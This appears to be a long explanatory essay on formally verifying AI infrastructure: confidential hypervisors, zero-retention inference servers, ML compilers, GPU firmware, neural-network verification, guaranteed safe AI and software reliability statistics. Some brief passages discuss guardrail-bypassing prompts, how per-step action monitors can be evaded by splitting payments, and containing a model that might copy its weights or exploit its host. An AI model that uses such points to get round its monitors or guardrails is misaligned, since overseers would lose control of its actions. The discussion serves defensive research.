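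The Nitro engine is the most advanced case at the hypervisor layer. On Intel processors, firmware called the TDX Module instead protects a virtual machine even from the hypervisor. In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026) applied six automatic C analysis tools to this module. The way the firmware's C code is written caused many of the difficulties. For example, it may set two halves of a status code separately and then read them together as one number, which some tools do not support. Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs* calls the gap between industrial firmware and academic tools structural, though several tool developers are already working on it.

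The operating system is harder to prove correct because AI servers normally run Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code and no complete specification. The GPU's driver adds more code with full privileges. Restricting what a compromised Linux system can reach is more realistic. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers designed to protect a model's weights from foreign states. These would divide the system into partitions, connect some of them through data diodes (hardware that lets data pass in only one direction), and use formally verified protocols wherever data cross between partitions. Engineers would then have to verify the protocols at a few small crossing points instead of all the software on either side.

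RAND's researchers think such a data centre could be built now. However, its software would be fixed and its connections limited, so they recommend it for national security and emergency response, not as a general replacement for the cloud.

### The serving program

A serving program receives requests, runs the model and returns the answers. Many providers promise not to keep a customer's data afterwards, a policy called "zero data retention", but customers usually cannot check. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) lists several recent failures. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, and OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to providers, removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. Notion disclosed that another provider, Fireworks AI, had kept data despite a contract forbidding it.

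Secure hardware solves only part of this problem. A processor can run a program in a protected area of memory and sign a report that identifies the program. The customer can then check that the provider is running the approved software, but that software might still log every prompt. Kang's team audited six such systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In one, the check could pass even though the provider was running a different model.

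The hardware shows which program is running, and a proof can show that this program never keeps or leaks a request. Kang presents two programs that combine the hardware check with such a proof.

The first, Verity, runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Its theorem requires each successful response to depend only on the current request and the approved model, and to return through the requesting client's encrypted channel. Memory safety is not enough to guarantee this. While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for each word or part of a word in a table called the KV cache. Suppose Alice's medical record fills 1,000 entries and Bob's next request needs only 200. If the program fails to reset the table's length, Bob's answer can draw on the 800 entries left over from Alice. Every address is valid, so a memory-safety proof would still succeed. Verity's theorem excludes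 this error because Alice's record could affect Bob's response.

The second, Bastion, concerns llama2.c, an existing C program of about 700 lines that runs Llama 2 models. The proof covers the compiled executable and required no change to the source. It shows that the program cannot create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel. The theorem holds for any weights in the layout of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, including weights an attacker has chosen. Because the proof does not rely on understanding the model, it gives no assurance about the text the program writes to the channel.

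Commercial serving programs are much more complicated because they process many customers' requests together and spread a large model over many GPUs, which creates more places where data can mix. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to build serving software with machine-checked guarantees, using AI to do much of the proof work. Its collaborators include Imperial College London and the Swiss technical university EPFL. The British research agency ARIA funds the project, which has only just begun. It covers denial of service as well as isolation, since businesses and governments now depend on these programs being available.

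### Accelerator code and firmware

It seems easy to specify a compiler for machine learning: the compiled code should compute the function that the model's definition describes. The difficulty is rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order its compiler chooses for speed. CompCert cannot reorder sums this way because it must preserve the source program's floating-point results. A correctness theorem for a machine-learning compiler must either allow some differences in the results and bound their size, or treat the numbers as exact and leave rounding to a separate analysis.

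In *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language* (2024), Liu, Bernstein and colleagues used Rocq to prove that a compiler for a small language of array calculations is correct. The compilers that AI companies use are far larger and change constantly. Alcides Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that SF-Tensor, a start-up, is formalising NVIDIA's PTX language in Lean to prove GPU programs correct. NVIDIA's own software translates PTX into the machine instructions that the chip runs, so a proof about PTX would depend on that translation, much as seL4's first proof depended on GCC.

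For now, developers mostly check this software by comparing it with existing software. *Numbat* (CloudKites AI Lab, 2026) describes a new machine-learning system whose developers treat a widely used existing one as the specification and test against it at five levels, from single operations to whole training runs. They need so many levels because a faulty training run usually finishes and produces a slightly worse model instead of crashing. These tests don't prove the new system correct, and they would miss any error that both systems share.

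Firmware is a better candidate for proof, and here a leading chip company already uses it. According to Ochem (2020), in *Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra*, NVIDIA has been investigating SPARK for its most sensitive firmware since 2018. SPARK is a version of the Ada programming language in which programmers write contracts and a tool tries to prove them. AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era* reports two levels of use. For its most critical components, NVIDIA proves that there are no run-time errors. For root-of-trust code, it also proves that the program conforms to its specification. (A root of trust is the code that every later security check relies on, such as the code that checks whether other firmware is genuine before it runs.)

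Daniel Rohrer, NVIDIA's head of software security, told AdaCore, which sells SPARK, that "testing security is pretty much impossible" because it is hard to know when you are done. He gave this as the reason for using SPARK. NVIDIA's *Maximum Security Vision* also describes the use of Ada and SPARK in some firmware for self-driving cars.

A SPARK proof covers the modules written in SPARK, not the rest of the chip's software or the hardware. The University of Illinois thesis *Binary lifting and formal verification of control algorithms in embedded firmware* therefore uses fuzzing to complement such proofs. It tests firmware for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in an emulator, including modules written in Ada and SPARK.

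Even if every layer were proved correct, the proofs would still have to be connected, because each layer's assumptions must match what the layer below guarantees. In a talk listed by the seL4 Foundation, Anjana Rajan of Atalanta warns that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". One way to address this is to design all the layers together. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that a formal-methods specialist did so in five weeks with a group of AI agents, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The strength of the verification varies from layer to layer, and the paper does not claim that others could repeat the result. The result is encouraging for anyone who can start from scratch, but companies that run AI services already have millions of lines of code.

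### Why the weights are different

A neural network's weights are data, and the program that uses them mostly multiplies and adds. People can prove that this program does the arithmetic correctly, but the proof would hold equally for a helpful model and a dangerous one.

Proving that a model "gives safe answers" would require defining safety in terms of inputs and outputs. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a common painkiller, but the same answer could be fatal for a person in crisis. Both may ask in the same words, so no rule about the text alone can separate the two requests. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, describes safety for chatbots as "less well-defined" than for robots and control systems because it depends on context.

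A second model could act as the specification by scoring each answer for safety. "The score is always above 0.9" is a precise statement and in principle provable. But the theorem would be only as good a guarantee of safety as the second model's scoring, because it would still hold if that model wrongly scored a harmful answer as safe.

Some neural networks have usable specifications. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks' inputs are quantities such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers can state what the networks should do when that aircraft is far away and much slower.

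For image classifiers, the usual property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the label. Take a very small network that reports a stop sign if its score is above zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

score = h₂ − h₁

For the input x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. If each input changes by up to 0.25, h₁ is at most 1.5 and h₂ is at least 2.5, so the score is at least 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

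If each input can change by up to 0.6, the same method fails. It gives h₁ ≤ 2.2 and h₂ ≥ 1.8, and so a lowest possible score of −0.4. As in the Astrée examples, this is a false alarm, because h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. The verifier can split the problem into two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8.

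The label is therefore safe after all. But every unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases. Each ACAS Xu network had 300 such units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical tools therefore use better approximations to avoid most of the splits. Newer verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can handle image networks with millions of parameters, but usually only for very small changes to one image at a time. Llama 2 in Bastion's proof has 7 billion parameters, and the leading language models are much larger.

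Robustness would also be of limited use for language, because a good model should respond differently after some small changes to a request, such as deleting the word "not".

Other researchers aim for weaker guarantees about large models. *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI* (Singh, 2026) presents methods for certifying properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations. In earlier work, Singh's group drew prompts at random from a precisely defined set and calculated bounds on how often the model would respond badly. If 10,000 random prompts produce no bad response, the true rate for that set is below about 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Such a bound is more informative than an ordinary benchmark score, but it is closer to statistical testing than to the proofs in earlier sections, and it doesn't apply to prompts chosen by an attacker.

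It may be impossible, even in principle, to guard a model against every harmful prompt. According to NIST, the US standards agency, its scientist Apostol Vassilev has proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get the model to disregard its rules. The proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Such a prompt may still be hard to find, and developers can make attacks slower and more expensive.

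It is often easier to specify what an AI agent may do than what it may say. "Never issue a refund without an order number" is a rule about actions, and a small program can check it before each action. People can verify that program in the ordinary way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews 38 studies, concludes that this kind of monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production. The monitoring's guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. For example, a limit of $1,000 per payment would not stop an agent from making ten payments of $900. In one study the survey cites, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the agent completing its task safely.

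### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems much more capable than people. Such a system might find every weakness testers had missed, but it could not do what is mathematically impossible. They expected AI to write the proofs, which it now does. They also hoped AI tools could extract the algorithms a network has learned and rewrite them as ordinary code, which people could verify. Nobody has yet done that for a large language model.

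*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a more general scheme with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm.

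An invented example shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump, and the specification is that a patient's blood sugar must not fall below 4 units. The world model assumes that each dose lowers blood sugar by between 1 and 3 units. If the level is 10, two doses are provably safe, because 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. But if the patient has been running and each dose lowers the level by 4, two doses lower it to 2. The theorem is still true of the model, but the model's assumption about doses was wrong for this patient.

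Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this problem is unavoidable for the most serious risks, because nobody can model the physical world and human behaviour accurately enough. Dickson compares the scheme with structural engineers' simulations of buildings and bridges, which estimate forces and tolerances, whereas guaranteed safe AI is supposed to provide something much stronger. Its supporters can reply that a model need not be exact if it is cautious. With the pump, one could assume that a dose lowers the level by as much as 5, but the system could then give only one dose, which may be too little for most patients. For an AI system that advises a government or writes to millions of people, it is hard to see what a cautious but useful model would contain.

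seL4 supports Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that a proof can hold against an attacker of any intelligence. Its theorem already covers whatever a hostile program might do, so a cleverer one has no additional options within the model. CompCert shows that a proof can cover an unlimited number of cases, in this instance every program that the compiler accepts.

seL4 and CompCert both support Dickson's point about the accuracy of models. Their proofs rely on models of processors, which engineers designed and documented, yet those models were still incomplete. seL4's model left out caches, which allowed a crash, and CompCert's once put no limit on the size of an offset. Human beings are probably harder to model accurately, since they have no design documents to work from.

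The case for proof is strongest for software that confines an AI model. Proving that the model cannot read another customer's data or copy its own weights to the internet doesn't require predicting what people will do. But a useful model must send answers to someone, and isolation can't make those answers harmless. Boeing needed a geofence to protect its helicopter from false data sent over a permitted channel, and there is no obvious equivalent for advice or persuasion.

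Much recent work focuses on containment and security. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* still includes long-term research on the foundations of formal methods, but a second part of the programme applies current tools to practical problems, and Keystone's funding came from a 2026 call on cybersecurity. In *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025), a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI announced that it would focus more directly on AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Its two main reasons for the work are that AI agents might exploit weaknesses in the systems that run them and that AI-written code could make proofs affordable for infrastructure that was previously too expensive to verify.

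## What the cases share, and how much a proof adds to reliability

People use "formally verified" for very different achievements. The table compares the main cases. Its effort figures count different kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide.

| Case | Property proved | Level of code | Size | Effort | Main assumptions | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 | Safety functions meet their specification | B model, which a tool translates into Ada | 86,000 lines of Ada | 7.1 person-months for the interactive proofs alone | Right requirements, correct translation | No bug found in the proved software in its first ten years |
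| A340 flight control | No run-time errors | C source | 132,000 lines | Unknown; the final analysis took 80 minutes | Sensor ranges, time between restarts, compiler | Airline service |
| Airbus unit proof | Each function meets its contract | C source | Unknown | Less than unit testing | Right contracts, no run-time errors | Airline and military service |
| seL4 | Kernel meets its specification | C source; also the binary on 32-bit Arm | 8,500 lines of C | 11 person-years for the refinement proofs | Assembly, boot code, caches, hardware | No functional defect found in the verified code in over 15 years |
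| CompCert | Compiled code behaves as the source allows | Compiler passes in Rocq | 42,000 lines, mostly proof | 3 person-years | No undefined behaviour in the source, unproved steps at each end | No bug found in the proved passes |
| HACL* and EverCrypt | Memory safety, agreement with the standard, no timing that depends on secrets | F* source, some assembly | 43,000 lines of C and assembly | A person-week to several person-months per algorithm in HACL* | Solver, translation to C, C compiler | In Firefox since 2017 |
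| Nitro Isolation Engine | Core operations are correct and keep customers apart | Rust source | 330,000 lines of proof | Unknown | Rust compiler, hardware, unproved device code | Six months |
| xv6 | Console shows only permitted output | Binary | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | Two people with AI agents, 102 days | Processor and device models | Teaching |
| 123 open-source libraries | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | RISC-V binaries | 180 million lines of proof | Unknown | Model of Linux, no threads | Wide use, but mostly on other processors |

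### Where proof has been practical

Most programs with a full proof of correctness are small. The Line 14 software is ten times larger than seL4, but it needed few of the features that make a kernel difficult to verify. Verification is also easier when the code rarely changes, as on Line 14.

The developers also had a precise specification to prove their software against. Cryptographers can use published standards, and a compiler's specification is to preserve the meaning of the program it translates. Where no such specification existed, as with seL4, the developers had to write one.

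Heiser argues in *seL4* that the cost of the kernel's proof was justified only because many systems can reuse the kernel. Airbus and Dassault get a return on their proofs through repeated releases of the same program. Line 14 is an exception because its proof served a single railway.

AI may make reuse less important. Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the library proofs, reported in February 2026 that it had used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with about two person-days of human work. It estimated that the translation would have taken 2.75 person-years without AI. Translating known results is easier than proving new ones about a working program, so the saving on real software is probably smaller.

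Companies that use verified software in critical systems still test it. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, recommends this even when the proof is comprehensive, because testing checks the assumptions behind the proof. Engineers can use a tool to generate the tests from the specification, then run them on the real computer to see whether it behaves as the model predicts.

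### Differences between the proofs

Proving that a program has no run-time errors requires almost no specification, which is why Airbus could do it for flight-control software far larger than seL4. But a program with no run-time errors could still move the elevator the wrong way. Rushby thinks such narrow analyses may add very little to confidence that software will never fail dangerously. That seems right for flight control, where most of the danger comes from wrong commands. It is too pessimistic for a program that reads untrusted files, because attackers often exploit the memory errors that these proofs exclude.

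It also matters whether the proof is about a product or a tool. The seL4 proof is about one kernel. CompCert's proof applies to every program it compiles, but a manufacturer still needs a proof or tests of the program itself. An error in a widely used tool can affect many products.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

For an aircraft, regulators want to know how likely a failure is. US guidance defines a catastrophic failure as one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. It must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the whole life of an aircraft type. Rushby explains how engineers turned this into a number:

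1. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours.
2. Suppose that each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways. That makes 100 possible failures.
3. If each occurs less than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), the fleet should have fewer than one in its lifetime.

The calculation is rough. At exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet would have one catastrophic failure on average, and many fleets are larger.

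Regulators prescribe how manufacturers must develop and check software, rather than asking them to measure whether it meets this target. Under DO-178B, the standard in force when Rushby wrote, level B software had to meet 65 objectives and level A software 66. The extra objective was a stricter measure of test coverage. Yet level A is for systems that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, and level B, by Rushby's reckoning, is for those that may fail a hundred times as often. It is hard to see how one more objective could reduce failures a hundredfold.

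### Why testing cannot reach the target

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish such a low failure rate. They treated failures as random events because a program, though not random itself, receives random inputs, some of which may trigger a fault.

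If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after t hours without a failure, set this chance to 5 percent:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t

With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/t. The earlier estimate for Line 14 used this rule. For a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour, t has to be 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need about 340 years, and their inputs would have to match those of real flights.

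Airline service doesn't provide enough hours either. A330s and A340s had flown about 28 million hours when investigators reported on Qantas Flight 72. Even with no failures, those hours would have shown only that failures occur less than once in about 9 million hours.

Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem, such as extrapolating from the improvement as developers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a more cautious rule, under which assessors assume that a fix made no difference and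 count the failure that prompted it along with the earlier successes.

Another approach is to run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take the majority output. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often the versions on an aircraft fail together would again take an impractical amount of testing.

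Testing is enough for some systems. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, give the example of a nuclear protection system that has to act twice a year for 30 years, or 60 times in total. If it fails on one demand in 1,000, it has a 94 percent chance of acting correctly every time. By the 3/t rule, about 3,000 successful tests can establish a failure rate that low.

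Butler and Finelli's argument also limits what anyone can claim for proof. If nobody can measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, no experiment can show that formal verification achieves it, and any claim that it does needs a different kind of argument.

### The probability that a program has no faults

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed such an argument from an earlier idea of Littlewood's. They call a program perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Perfection differs from correctness, because a program that meets a wrong specification may be correct but isn't perfect.

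A program without faults never fails, so the chance of failure is

P(failure) = P(not fault-free) × P(failure given a fault)

If an assessor uses cautious estimates for both factors, their product is an upper limit on the risk. The assessor also has to judge the two factors separately, because evidence such as signs of careless work might raise both, and multiplying the average estimates would then make the risk look too low.

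Here is an example with invented numbers. An assessor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a flight-control program has a dangerous fault. The program has run for 300,000 hours in realistic tests without failing, so the assessor assumes that if it does have a fault, it fails at most once in 100,000 hours. The limit is then

0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.0000001 per hour

or one failure in 10 million hours. This is a hundred times better than the tests alone could show, but still a hundred times worse than the target. To reach the target with the same tests, the assessor's doubt would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

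Over a fleet's lifetime, the argument is stronger than this hourly figure suggests. Suppose the fleet flies 10 million hours. A program known to fail once in 10 million hours has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in that time. The program in the example has the same average rate but at most a 1 percent chance of ever failing, because there is a 99 percent chance that it has no fault. (If it does have one, it could fail 100 times, though the airline would presumably ground the fleet after the first.)

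Bertolino and Strigini conclude that for long periods of use, moderate confidence that a program is fault-free can be worth more than a very low failure rate. In their example, a million cars make 3 billion trips in total, and a critical system that fails once in a billion trips would have only a 5 percent chance of never failing. If people were 90 percent sure that the system had no dangerous fault, they could be at least 90 percent sure that it would never fail.

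### Pairing a simple program with a complex one

Littlewood and Rushby were mainly interested in systems with a backup. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was perfect. Its builders therefore only had to show that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software.

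Suppose the backup were a small program with a proof. Two ordinary programs tend to fail on the same difficult demands, so one can't just multiply their failure rates. But whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on which demand comes up. Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiply the chance that the main program fails by the chance that the backup has any fault. They make the pessimistic assumption that a faulty backup always fails when the main program does. They then add C, the chance of a problem that affects both, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. With values they consider plausible:

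C + P(main program fails) × P(backup not fault-free) = 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵

A proof might reduce the last factor from one in 100 to one in 10,000. That would only halve the total, to about 10⁻⁵, because the proof wouldn't change C. Littlewood and Rushby say a smaller value for C may be hard to justify, and British nuclear regulators recommend 10⁻⁵ as the limit for problems common to both systems.

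They also describe a case in which the requirements for a monitor were wrong. In 1997, an American Airlines A300 stalled and began to roll rapidly. Its monitoring software treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection, so when the aircraft really did roll that fast, the software triggered a reset and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. As with Qantas Flight 72, a proof that the code met its requirements would not have helped.

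### Where the probability could come from

The argument depends on the value of P(not fault-free), and a proof affects only part of it. In the flight-control example, suppose the 1 percent consists of 0.6 percent for dangerous mistakes in the requirements and 0.4 percent for mistakes in the code. If a proof reduced the second part to 0.01 percent, the total would still be 0.61 percent. Engineers also have to add the chance of hardware failure, which they usually estimate separately.

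Rushby suggests that, with enough scrutiny, an assessor might put the chance of an error in the formal specification at one in 10,000, the chance of a gap in what the analysis covers at the same figure, and the chance of a false result from the proof tool at one in 100,000 or less. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. They also exclude wrong requirements, which Rushby considers the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems.

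Rushby's figures for the specification and gaps look optimistic, given the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around three verified systems. However, he makes them conditional on careful checks, such as trying to prove statements that should follow from the specification. His figure for proof tools needs more support after the bugs in Lean's kernel than it did in 2009, when he knew of no false result that anyone had relied on.

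Experience with the program is another source of evidence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, use Bayesian statistics to update the probability that a program is free of faults as it runs without failing. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 percent probability that the program has a fault, and believes that any fault would cause a failure about once in 100,000 hours. After 300,000 hours without a failure, that probability falls to about 0.6 percent. But if the fault would cause a failure only once in 100 million hours, the probability stays at almost 10 percent. Experience therefore provides the least evidence that a proof worked when faults would rarely cause failures, which is also when proof matters most.

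In principle, assessors could use the record of earlier proofs to estimate how often a proof misses a fault. People have looked hard for bugs in seL4, CompCert and the three distributed systems, and nobody has reported a violation of a proved property while the assumptions held. Even if the proved code in all five is perfect, five successes are too few to show that such proofs rarely miss a fault. If 45 percent of them did, there would still be a 5 percent chance of five successes in a row. Supporting a figure of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 fault-free programs. All five systems also had bugs outside the proved parts, though not all of these would be dangerous.

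Bertolino and Strigini wanted statistics on how often formal proofs of similar programs had missed faults, and wrote in 1998 that nobody was collecting them. None of the cases in the table has a measured value for P(not fault-free) either.
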